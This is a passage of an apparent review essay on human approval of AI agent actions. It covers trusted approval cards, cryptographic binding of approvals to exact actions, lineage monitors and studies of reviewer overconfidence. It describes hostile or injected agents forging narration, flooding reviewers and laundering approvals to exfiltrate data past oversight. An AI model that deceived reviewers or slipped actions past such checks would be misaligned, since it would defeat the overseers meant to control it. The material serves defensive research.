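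Shortening the list lets fewer commands pass without review, but reviewers then see more prompts about harmless commands and may stop reading them. A longer list reduces those prompts but gives an attacker more tools to misuse. Weng concludes that a mediator that only examines commands as they leave the agent can balance these two problems but cannot avoid both.

That conclusion is convincing for a fixed analyser, but a better analyser improves the available options. When Weng added checks for more kinds of sensitive reads and writes, silent passes on the abuse catalogue fell from 15.0% to 10.0%. Weng suggests that further improvement may require monitoring programs as they run, as well as inspecting commands beforehand. This could reduce the number of commands that cannot be inspected, but the prototype does not attempt it.

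Banks face a milder version of the trade-off. *Secure confirmation of sensitive transaction data in modern Internet banking services* (Weigold and Hiltgen, 2011) combines confirmation of the payee on a trusted device with several levels of approved lists, so customers don't have to confirm every transaction. A bank's list can specify the account that will receive the money, whereas Weng's list specifies a tool, which may be able to read, change and send many different things.

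The comparison suggests that trust should cover less than a whole tool where possible. A company could let its agent email a summary to the auditor's known address without asking for approval, but still require approval for any new recipient. It could also give the agent a dedicated email tool instead of a general command line, so that the mediator could read the recipients and attachments and would have fewer arbitrary commands to interpret. Neither measure helps a coding agent that needs the command line, which is the case Weng studied.

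### Faithful displays and understandable displays

A display is faithful if it matches the action, and understandable if the reviewer can tell from it what will happen. Weng's guarantee covers only faithfulness. Many cryptocurrency wallets have had trusted screens for years, so they show what can go wrong with understandability.

Bruikman (2026) writes in *Clear Signing*, an Ethereum Foundation blog announcement, that wallets often show transactions in formats that are accurate but hard to interpret without technical expertise. People then approve payments they don't understand, which is called blind signing. In the $1.46 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, signers approved what looked like a legitimate transaction without checking the full details on their hardware device, according to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM.

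The remedy proposed in Ethereum's *ERC-7730* is a shared format for explaining transactions. A developer writes a file that specifies how wallets should turn a transaction's raw data into labelled fields. If the data contains a long whole number, for example, the file specifies which currency it refers to and where the decimal point goes. The wallet can then display "Send 100 USDT" (USDT is a digital currency), followed by the recipient's name.

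These files make the display more readable, but the display then depends on the files being correct. A wrong file could produce a clear but false description of a real transaction. Bruikman describes independent reviews of the files, with each wallet having its own list of accepted sources. An agent's approval screen would need similar care wherever it replaces raw values with friendly names, such as the mailing list name in the email example.

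Plain language seems to help people decide correctly. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 128 cryptocurrency users each judged six requests in a simulated wallet. Half saw a standard screen with mostly raw data. The others also saw a plain-language summary, highlighted details and a coloured risk label. The first group made the correct decision 67.9% of the time, and the second group 84.2%.

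The average unsafe approval rate for the two high-risk requests fell from about 35% with the standard screen to 14%. The average legitimate approval rate for the two low-risk requests rose from about 60% to 89%, so the improvement did not come from participants refusing more requests of every kind.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the new screen made the difference. Participants mentioned the risk labels more often than anything else, and some may have followed the colours without reading the summary. That would work only as long as the labels were right. One participant worried about this: "If it ever got something wrong, that would be worse than no explanation." Participants also had no real money at stake, and the reporting is inconsistent, since several statistical tests imply 103 participants instead of 128.

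In an earlier survey of 50 respondents by Qin and Duan, 78% said they checked the amount and 71% the recipient's address, but few looked at technical details such as the expiry time. This suggests that agent approval screens could lead with the recipients and the data that will leave the company, though designers would have to test this with their own reviewers.

Even a reviewer who understands every line of the email card sees only the email. The card shows that the attachment is an invoice summary but not which files the agent copied into it. Hossain and colleagues therefore argue that approving one action at a time cannot expose a forbidden workflow.

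## Tying an approval to one exact action

Even an accurate approval card gives no protection if the software then carries out a different action. An approval therefore needs binding, a technical guarantee that it is valid only for the exact action reviewed. European banks have been subject to such a rule for years, and designers of agent approvals have borrowed from it.

### The European payment rule

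EU law requires strong authentication when a customer starts an online payment, and the authentication must "dynamically link" the transaction to a specific amount and payee, according to a European Banking Authority Q&A. Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of a 2018 regulation, requires the bank to make the customer aware of the amount and payee, generate a code specific to both, and accept only a code that corresponds to what the customer originally agreed to. A thief who intercepts the code for a 50-euro payment to a bookshop therefore cannot use it to send 5,000 euros to someone else.

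The rule does not prescribe a technology, but a recital in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible bases for the code. For a batch of payments, the code must cover the total amount and the specific payees. The European Banking Authority was asked how that could work for a file with thousands of account numbers. It is technically manageable because a short code can represent a file of any length, but a customer is unlikely to read thousands of account numbers before approving them.

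Approval of an agent's action has to cover more than the code a bank uses to confirm a payment. The amount and payee are most of what matters in a payment, but an email has a subject, body text, attachments and perhaps several recipients. Kodathala and colleagues therefore require an approval to cover every argument of the call.

### A payment of 1,200 euros

Suppose the invoice agent asks to pay 1,200 euros to a supplier called Northfield Paper. In Agent Step-Up, the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, the request goes through five steps:

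1. **Standard form.** The gateway rewrites the call in a fixed format, so that two ways of writing the same call come out identical. Email addresses become lower case, for example, and file paths become absolute. The result also records who is asking, in which session, and when the request expires.
2. **Digest.** The gateway puts the standard form through SHA-256, a function that turns text of any length into a code of 256 bits. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different code, and nobody knows how to find two texts with the same one.
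3. **Display.** The gateway stores the call, draws a card from it and serves the card to the reviewer's phone. The agent receives only a reference number for the pending approval.
4. **Signature.** If the reviewer approves, the phone signs a message that contains the digest. It uses a passkey, a secret signing key that the phone holds.
5. **Execution.** The gateway checks the signature, confirms that the approval is still valid and unused, marks it as used and executes the call it stored in step 3.

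In symbols, let Δ be the call in standard form and H the SHA-256 function. The gateway computes

h = H(Δ)

c = H(tag, h, id, n, g)

and the phone signs c. Here *tag* is a fixed label for this kind of message, *id* is the reference number of the approval, and *n* is a number that the gateway uses only once. The last item, *g*, is the digest of any standing rule that the reviewer creates at the same time, and is otherwise empty. Because c depends on all five, a signature for one approval does not fit another.

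After the reviewer approves, the agent contacts the gateway again with the reference number and may resend the payment details. The table shows what happens in six cases.

| What the agent sends | Digest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 euros to Northfield Paper, account ending 4471, invoice 308 | Matches | The payment runs |
| The same, but 1,250 euros | Different | Refused |
| The same, but an account ending 4417 | Different | Refused |
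| The same, but invoice 309 | Different | Refused |
| The original details again, after the payment | Matches | Refused, because the approval is used up |
| The original details for the first time, after the expiry time | Matches | Refused, because the approval has expired |

Since the gateway executes its own stored copy, changed details can only lead to a refusal. If the agent needs to pay 1,250 euros, it has to make a new request, and the reviewer sees a new card.

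A matching digest does not stop the agent from paying the same invoice twice, so the approval also has to be valid only once. This requirement is easy to overlook. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that separates planning, approval and execution. The system's designers made approvals single-use only after their measurements showed the need, and the paper lists this among the properties that should be stated explicitly.

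Agent Step-Up takes about 3.5 milliseconds to hold back a call and about 3.4 to check a passkey approval, not counting network delays. Nearly all of the burden is the reviewer's time.

### Where binding stops helping

Binding preserves whatever the reviewer approved, including mistakes. If a fraudulent invoice had already replaced Northfield Paper's account number, the digest would protect the wrong account. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) similarly argues that signing the requirements one agent hands to another guards against tampering on the way but leaves in place any errors made before the signing. Information on the card can help the reviewer catch such errors. Agent Step-Up checks whether each recipient is new, and a new recipient would give the reviewer a reason to phone the supplier.

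An action can also do more than its arguments describe. In a test reported in *Approval Laundering*, with no attacker involved, an agent ran the exact command a user had approved to save code changes. A script already in the project then added a file the user had not meant to include. This happened in 9 of 20 runs. A credential that bound seven fields of the approval made no significant difference, because every field still matched. Payments are less exposed to this problem than commands because a payment call's arguments describe most of its effect.

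Finally, an action has to exist before anyone can compute its digest. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) contrasts two requests to a coding agent. In the first, the operator has already reviewed an exact change and only wants the agent to apply it, so the operator can fix the digest in advance. In the second, the operator asks the agent to find and repair a bug, so nobody can compute the digest until the agent has written the repair. Similarly, when someone approves a plan, the actions it leads to don't exist yet. The plan may be worth reviewing, but those actions need their own approvals or a standing rule that covers them.

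### Agent Step-Up's seven properties

Agent Step-Up (Kodathala et al., October 2026) starts from the common comparison between agent approvals and two-factor login. By its criterion, an approval is a real second factor only if taking over the agent is not enough to produce it and it covers exactly the action that executes. The paper divides this criterion into seven properties, all in the earlier table of failures. Agent Step-Up provides them as follows.

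| Property | How Agent Step-Up provides it |
|---|---|
| Agent independence | The card and signature pass between the gateway and the phone. Registering a first passkey takes a one-time token that arrives outside the agent's channels |
| Effect binding | The phone signs a message that contains the digest, and the gateway executes the stored call |
| Freshness and single use | Each approval has a one-time number and an expiry time, and the gateway uses it up in a single indivisible step |
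| Trusted rendering | The gateway draws the card from the stored call and folds the agent's explanation into a box marked as untrusted |
| Non-repudiation | The gateway keeps the phone's signature as a receipt that outsiders can check |
| Scope integrity | If the reviewer ticks "allow similar", the gateway writes the rule itself. Recipients and accounts stay fixed, and the amount has a cap |
| Flood resistance | The gateway limits requests and pending cards, and locks the agent out after repeated refusals |

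Little of this is new, as Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge. Earlier designs, one of them from Microsoft, already tied a one-time approval to a digest. The study's main value is in testing how much each part contributes. The researchers also found that in four of the eight approval mechanisms whose binding they could measure, the action that ran could differ from the one approved.

### The formal proof and its hypotheses

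Kodathala and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that proves or refutes statements about security protocols. In their model, the hostile agent chooses every call and writes every explanation, sees all signatures and everything the gateway returns to it, and can send the gateway any message. The proofs hold for any number of sessions.

Some of the guarantees depend on three hypotheses:

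- **The reviewer reads the card.** The reviewer decides from the trusted fields and ignores the agent's explanation.
- **Enrolment is closed.** Only the person who holds the device can register that person's first passkey.
- **The page is honest.** The page that asks the phone for a signature shows the card that belongs to that signature.

| Guarantee | Hypotheses it needs |
|---|---|
| Each approval leads to at most one execution | None |
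| If an action ran under an approval, the reviewer's device had signed its digest | Closed enrolment |
| If an outsider's check of a receipt succeeds, the device signed exactly that approval | Closed enrolment |
| If an action ran under an approval, the reviewer had approved that action | All three |
| If an action ran under an "allow similar" rule, it stayed within the tool, recipient and amount the reviewer approved | All three |

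The researchers also removed the hypotheses one at a time, and each time Tamarin found an attack on the guarantees that depended on the missing one. In total, it checked 53 statements about Agent Step-Up and several weaker designs, and each turned out true or false as the researchers had expected.

The proof is strongest on what machines do. The guarantee that matters most to a company, that a person approved this action, assumes that the person reads the card, which no protocol can prove. The proof also covers a simplified model of the protocol, which treats the digest function as perfect and omits the free text that an "allow similar" rule lets vary. A mistake in the gateway's 5,600 lines of code could break a guarantee even if the proof is correct.

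### What each component added

To see what each property contributed, Kodathala and colleagues tested nine approval designs on the same gateway, most of which lacked one or two of them. They ran 27,108 scripted trials, then added 609 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines ordinary agent tasks with planted instructions. No people took part. Simple programs acted as the approvers, and language models did so in a separate experiment.

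Binding gave the clearest result. Attacks that altered or reused an action after approval succeeded every time when an approval covered a whole run or session, but never succeeded against Agent Step-Up. This follows almost directly from the design, but it means that the protection from binding does not depend on how attentive the reviewer is.

Trusted cards helped most when the agent lied about its action. In the AgentDojo cases, attacks with forged narration succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw only the agent's description and 3% of the time when the approver saw the trusted card. The policy allowed the actions in that 3% without asking anyone. The simulated approver checked every detail of the card against the task, more thoroughly than any person would, so 3% is close to a best case.

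The trusted card did not help one less careful approver, a program that treated the agent's explanation as true whenever it was on the screen. Attacks on it succeeded 54% of the time with either display. Removing the explanation from the card reduced this to 5%. Agent Step-Up hides the explanation until the reviewer opens it, which is a sensible compromise if reviewers sometimes need the agent's reasons, but the experiments do not show how often people would open it and believe it.

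The researchers also tested a card that showed only payee and amount, as a bank would. With an approver that overlooked some differences, attacks succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 6% for the full card. The gateway bound every argument in both cases, but the short card left out details the approver needed to see, such as an extra email recipient. The two fields of the payment rule are therefore too few for general-purpose agents.

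#### Language models as approvers

Some products already let a language model decide on approvals, so Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine companies. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 near misses, which are harmless requests that resemble attacks but do what the user asked. Every model caught more attacks with the trusted card than with only the agent's description, and the overall rate rose from 30% to 98%, as mentioned earlier. Some of the misses without the card were inevitable because some descriptions gave no hint of an attack.

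The cards also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless near misses, up from none. Most of this came from a flaw in the test material. To avoid using real content, the researchers filled message texts with placeholders, which appeared on the card but not in the agent's description. In 88 of the 103 refusals of harmless cards, the models gave the placeholder as a reason. Without those refusals, the rate would be about 2%. The flaw cannot explain the improvement on attacks, since the catch rate would still be 92% if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

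Unlike the program that relied on what the agent said, these models did about equally well with or without the agent's explanation on the card. That is encouraging for automated approval, but it may not apply to human reviewers, who get tired and may prefer a fluent sentence to a list of fields. The test set was also small, and the same team wrote both the attacks and the cards.

#### The second device and flooding

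Using a separate phone added no measurable benefit. A trusted card on the agent's own machine gave the same result as Agent Step-Up in every AgentDojo case and in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons. The other three comparisons differed because only the phone version offered "allow similar". That option helped one simulated approver by sparing it from judging each new request, but it hurt a careless one because a single hasty tick also approved later actions.

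None of the experiments tampered with the display on the agent's machine, so their finding of no benefit is weak evidence about machines that an attacker has taken over. The case for a phone is that it still works when the agent's machine can no longer be trusted and holds a key the agent cannot use. A company that already isolates its agents well may gain little security from the extra device, but it would still have a better record.

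The gateway's limits on requests helped only partly against flooding. Flooding always succeeded against the main simulated approver without the limits, and succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with them. The limits give an attacker fewer chances, but a fallible approver can still make a mistake on any remaining request. These percentages depend on the error rates that the researchers assumed.

On ordinary AgentDojo tasks the protection cost little. The simulated approvers let all 97 tasks finish, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task.

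### Signed approval records

Agent Step-Up keeps the phone's signature after the action has run. If someone later disputes Northfield Paper's payment, an auditor with the reviewer's public key can check which account and amount the phone signed for, without relying on the company's logs. A code made with a secret shared by the gateway and phone would not allow this, because anyone able to check the code could also have created it.

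Auditors could compare records from different products more easily if the records shared a format. Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, proposes a format in which a named approver signs the digest of the action, a reference to the relevant policy, a one-time number and a validity period. Anyone can then verify the receipt offline. The proposal is an individual draft from the company EMILIA Protocol, not a standard, and products do not have to follow it.

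### The Verifiable Action Card

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies binding to web browsers that an agent operates. Web pages complicate approval because whoever runs the page chooses the button labels and can change a form after the reviewer has looked at it.

Their software reads the pending action from the form itself, including the destination, recipient and amount. It shows these on a card in the browser's own interface, where the page cannot draw, with "Deny" as the default. When the request leaves the browser, the software compares it with the approved values. If they differ, it stops the action and shows the card again.

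This binds fewer details than Agent Step-Up does. Irshad and colleagues list the recipient and amount as the values to compare in one passage, and add the type of action and its target in another. Either list suits a payment better than an email, whose wording also matters. The comparison ignores differences in spacing and capitalization, which reduces false alarms. Irshad and colleagues trust the browser's interface, the software that operates the page, and the computer running both, but assume that the language model may be compromised. Nothing is signed, so an outsider has no independent proof of the approval.

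In tests with five language models, attacks succeeded in 78% of trials with no approval step and in 72% with an ordinary approval prompt that repeated the page's own label. No attacks succeeded with the card. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% without any approval step.

The approver was again a program, and it refused every action that the card marked as high-risk. The 0% therefore shows that the card marked every attack in the set of 13 scenarios, but not that a person would have refused them. The program also followed different rules in the two conditions. It looked for alarming words in the ordinary prompt, but obeyed the risk label on the card. This difference may account for part of the improvement, so Irshad and colleagues go too far in attributing all of it to the more faithful display.

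### Key-isolated threshold signing

Agent Step-Up and the Verifiable Action Card both depend on a single approver. *From Review to Authorization* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) presents KITA, a design for high-stakes approvals that depends on a group instead. It uses threshold signatures, in which several parties each hold a share of a secret key and at least *t* of them must act together to produce a valid signature. According to *Approval Laundering*, KITA keeps these shares out of the process that runs the language model and tolerates an attacker who controls fewer than *t* of the places where review and signing happen.

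If the company in the payment example had three signers and set *t* at two, an attacker would need to compromise two of them, by stealing their phones or coercing them, to release the 1,200 euros.

A simpler arrangement keeps the whole key in one secure hardware module, which signs after enough people have approved. This looks similar from outside, but *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (2026) points out that the module is still a single point of compromise. An attacker who can make it use the key can sign without any approvals.

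| | Agent Step-Up | Verifiable Action Card | KITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it binds | Every argument of the call, with the session and expiry time | Recipient and amount, and in one description also the type of action and its target | A high-stakes authorisation, to the agreement of at least *t* signers |
| How it does so | A phone signs the digest, and the gateway executes the stored call | The browser compares the outgoing request with the approved values | Signers combine their shares of a key into one signature |
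| Whom it trusts | The gateway, the reviewer's phone and the page that shows the card | The browser's interface, the software that operates the page and the computer | The group as a whole, as long as fewer than *t* members are compromised |

Threshold signing takes more of people's time. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) considers a similar scheme for robots and predicts that waiting for supervisors to respond may cause more delay than the cryptography. Extra signers add little protection if they all read the same misleading description, since each of them may sign in good faith. A company that wants two people to approve large payments would still need to give both of them a trusted card.

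## Judging an action by the steps that led to it

An approval can release data that the user told the agent not to send, even if the display is accurate, the approval covers only one exact action and two people have signed it. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, the auditor should receive only summary totals, but the misled agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks to email it to the auditor. The user has permitted the email tool and approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The email breaks the user's rule only because of what the agent put in the attachment several steps earlier.

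Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, one that a reviewer can recognize only by relating the pending action to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a banned recipient, is evident from the tool call alone. A reviewer who opened report.csv would see the problem here, since raw rows don't look like totals, but many files don't show where their contents came from.

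Cumulative violations don't always involve files. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that recovers from a failed step by using a permitted tool, but applies the operation to every account instead of one. A plan can also go out of date if the policy changes before the agent finishes.

### How lineage tracking works

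Lineage tracking records which earlier data each new file or message came from. The idea comes from information-flow control, a field of computer security that *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) dates to the 1970s. In the Cumulative Consent Ledger, the lineage tracker uses the trusted recorder's list of tool calls, with their arguments and effects.

For each item z, the tracker keeps a set of ancestors, L(z). When the agent writes a new item z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the tracker applies this rule:

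L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The new item inherits at least the ancestors of all its inputs. In the example, L(report.csv) includes the raw invoice rows as soon as the agent writes the file. If the agent then pastes part of report.csv into another document, that document also inherits the raw rows as ancestors, whatever it is named.

The rule overestimates on purpose, because the tracker cannot measure how much of each input ended up in the output. In the invoice example, an honest summary also descends from the raw rows, since the agent has to add them up, so a monitor that checked only ancestry would block the email the user asked for. The policy also has to specify which transformations the user allows, and the monitor has to check how the agent produced the attachment from the rows.

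Language models make lineage harder to track than in ordinary software. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) points out that a model may rewrite a source completely, or let it influence the choice of action without repeating any of it. An agent may also store information in memory and use it days later. The paper's tool, NeuroTaint, looks for similar meaning as well as matching text, and tests whether the agent would have acted differently without a given source. On 400 scenarios that the researchers built themselves, it scored 0.93 out of 1 on a combined measure of missed and false detections, compared with 0.52 for an earlier system. But NeuroTaint analyses logs after a run, so it suits review of finished work better than approval prompts.

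### Why "unknown" is separate from "violation"

Before each consequential action, the ledger's monitor works out what the action would do, given the earlier steps, and compares that effect with the user's policy. It returns one of three verdicts:

- **Unknown**: the record of the relevant steps is incomplete.
- **Violation**: the record is complete, and the effect would break the policy.
- **Allowed**: the record is complete, and the effect would not break the policy.

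Not every system separates the first two. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that labels any source it cannot identify as unknown, then treats that source as hostile. When used to block actions, this cautious rule has the same result as the tested version of the ledger, which also blocked unknowns.

The difference matters more for a human reviewer. A violation comes with a chain of recorded events that the reviewer can check, and normally calls for refusal. An unknown means the record has a gap, perhaps because a tool did not report which files it read. The reviewer may be able to fill it by asking a colleague or opening the file. If a screen used the same warning for both, reviewers would learn that warnings often have no evidence behind them. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknowns to a person and stating what evidence is missing, but did not test this.

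### The ledger study

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when they can see the earlier steps. They compared the conventional prompt with three other screens, showing each of the four to a separate group of 20 volunteers. The 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, in workflows of up to 12 steps.

The second screen added the exact arguments of the tool call. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a complete log in time order. The ledger contained the same facts as the log but organized them around the result. It showed the user's restriction word for word, the exact transfer and, directly above the buttons, a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Reviewers could open the events behind that statement. The ledger gave no verdict, so they still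 had to compare the result with the restriction.

| Screen | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

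The gap between the approval rates for legitimate and unsafe requests grew from 37 percentage points with the conventional prompt to 62 with the ledger, so reviewers were better at telling the two apart. However, they also refused slightly more legitimate requests and took about twice as long. At the median times, 100 requests would take about 27 minutes with the conventional prompt and 55 with the ledger.

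Most of the improvement came from the information added between the conventional prompt and the log. The first two screens didn't show the user's restriction, so many mistakes on those screens may reflect missing information rather than carelessness. The third screen added both the restriction and the log, so the study can't show how much each contributed. Restating the restriction is far easier than adding the log and would be worth testing alone.

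The evidence that the ledger's organization helps is weaker. After adjusting for the type of task, its length and the order of the requests, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger lowered the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 points compared with the log. If their statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between a reduction of 19.7 points and an increase of 3.8 (the 95% credible interval), so it may be zero. The ledger's speed advantage over the log, about 5 seconds per decision, is only slightly more certain, because its interval runs from 0.1 to 11 seconds.

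The ledger made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too short to explain such a chain, which may be right. But the ledger had less room to help here, because reviewers who read the log already did better on these requests than on cumulative violations in general, of which they approved 29 of 80. Chance could also explain the result, since there were only 30 decisions per screen.

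### Testing the monitor

The volunteers saw only correct statements about an action's consequences. A real product would depend on its monitor to work out those consequences, so Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor without people. They ran two agents built on small open language models through 24 attack scenarios and 24 matching harmless ones, with five repetitions. In one setting every action went ahead, and in the other the software blocked violations and unknowns.

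| Agent | Blocking | Forbidden effects in 120 attack runs | Harmless tasks completed out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 52 | 104 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 6 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 58 | 110 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 | 106 |

In a second test, on 120 decision points with a known violation, the monitor detected 107, returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. It caught 95% of local violations and 86% of cumulative ones. On 120 harmless decision points it raised five false alarms. Each check took about 24 milliseconds and needed no language model.

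The monitor caught 60% of cumulative violations with the links between files and their sources removed, and only 20% with all memory of earlier steps removed. Without the user's own policy, it caught 37.5% and raised three times as many false alarms, so generic warnings about sensitive actions are a poor substitute for the restriction the user gave.

The monitor also needs complete records. When the researchers withheld part of the event data, it caught about 64% of cumulative violations, and when it blocked actions it couldn't assess, only 76.7% of harmless tasks finished. Systems that use tools from many suppliers may well have such gaps in their records. All these figures come from only 24 attack scenarios, with scripted variations of each.

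Even so, automatic blocking looks stronger than human review for rules that software can check. With blocking on, 6 of the 58 forbidden actions that the first agent proposed took effect (about 10%), whereas people with the ledger approved 24%. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different cases, but it supports the researchers' advice to let software enforce clear rules and save people's time for uncertain cases. *ToolGuardian* (2026) relies entirely on automatic checks. For example, it blocks a network connection that follows access to sensitive local data, even if the policy permits each action separately.

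Nobody has yet tested how reviewers respond when the ledger is wrong. In the seven missed cases, a reviewer would see a well-organized screen with nothing alarming on it.

### Faster review and false confidence

Other research suggests that a better-organized screen can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows a long record of its steps with screenshots.

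In the first study, participants used the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common cause was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, and participants noticed three of those times.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished run. Participants recognized a wrong answer 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the process had looked reasonable. The three designs used different tasks, so the percentages are only suggestive, but the participants' explanation is plausible. A sensible plan can still go wrong at one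 step, and a flowchart emphasizes the plan but hides how well the agent carried out each step.

For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the agent's full record. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the evidence was missing, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Like the ledger, this display separated "unknown" from "violated". Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the old one.

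| Result | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when they accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new display did not help them catch more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. With the old display, lower confidence gave some warning of a mistake, but with the new one participants were about as confident in their wrong acceptances as in their right ones. The size of this rise in confidence is uncertain because it is based on only 11 wrong acceptances per display.

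This seems to conflict with the ledger study, in which stated confidence matched accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. The difference may be due to where the displayed information came from. The researchers made the check marks by hand from the agent's own record, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green check mark. The ledger's statements came from recorded events and were correct. A tidy display can make people trust whatever it shows, so it is safest when its contents come from trusted rendering.

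In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) found a similar pattern with better evidence. Their tool picks out the web pages behind an agent's answer and reopens them with the same filters and searches, so that people can check the answer on the page. Fourteen participants each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. They took an average of 130 seconds to reach a correct result with the tool and 168 without it, and their confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7 with the tool. Accuracy was 82% with the tool and 75% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, participants with the tool still submitted a wrong answer 32% of the time.

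Participants' opinions of a display are therefore weak evidence of which errors they will catch. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a branching view of an agent's decisions with 14 researchers, who reported a better understanding of the run and a much lower workload. Those benefits matter to people who return to hours of unattended work, but they don't show that the researchers would notice a bad decision.

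### Confident reviewers and silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail where programmers' checking fails. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, failed the automatic checks in another third, and had a silent defect in the rest, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a written requirement. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

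Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects and handed in the other 43. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was nearly as high for missed defects as for fixed ones. The researchers traced how far each review got:

| Where the review ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required checks | 6 |
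| The participant checked further, but only in general ways | 23 |
| The participant tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| The participant recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| The participant fixed the defect | 28 |

Reviewers most commonly failed by checking without a particular risk in mind, such as when they reran the supplied example or asked the agent to look over its own code. They rarely skipped checking altogether. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example could not reveal this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

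Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes the repair, so this difference does not prove that slower review catches more. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably showed who would find a defect, so software would have trouble using such signals to detect that a reviewer had stopped thinking critically.

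A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so this needs a larger study. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their first results. Practice may also have contributed to this improvement.

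### What explanations add

Reviewers in these studies had plenty of explanation, but they lacked a reason to doubt a particular claim or an easy way to test it. More narration from the agent would not provide either, and a fluent account of a sensible process might discourage people from checking.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave 125 people difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong, and asked whether each answer was correct. Most participants couldn't solve the problems themselves, which put them in much the same position as a reviewer who cannot judge a technical action alone.

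| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Arguments for and against lowered acceptance of wrong answers the most, while still raising acceptance of right answers. Full reasoning hardly changed acceptance of wrong answers, and the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was as large as with arguments for and against. These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that full reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. With 25 people in each group, differences of a few points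 are uncertain.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared passages from the original document with explanations by a language model. Both made checking more efficient without reducing overall accuracy, but the explanations increased reliance on the AI and the passages reduced it. This seems to favour approval screens that show the recorded event, such as the step that copied the raw rows, over ones that show a paragraph about why the email is fine.

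Designers can also direct reviewers' attention to the agent's assumptions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts with prompts meant to make them think. Those prompted about the plan's assumptions missed errors least often, and those given "what if" questions missed them most often. The difference between these two groups was the only statistically significant one in missed errors.

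### Choosing which steps to show

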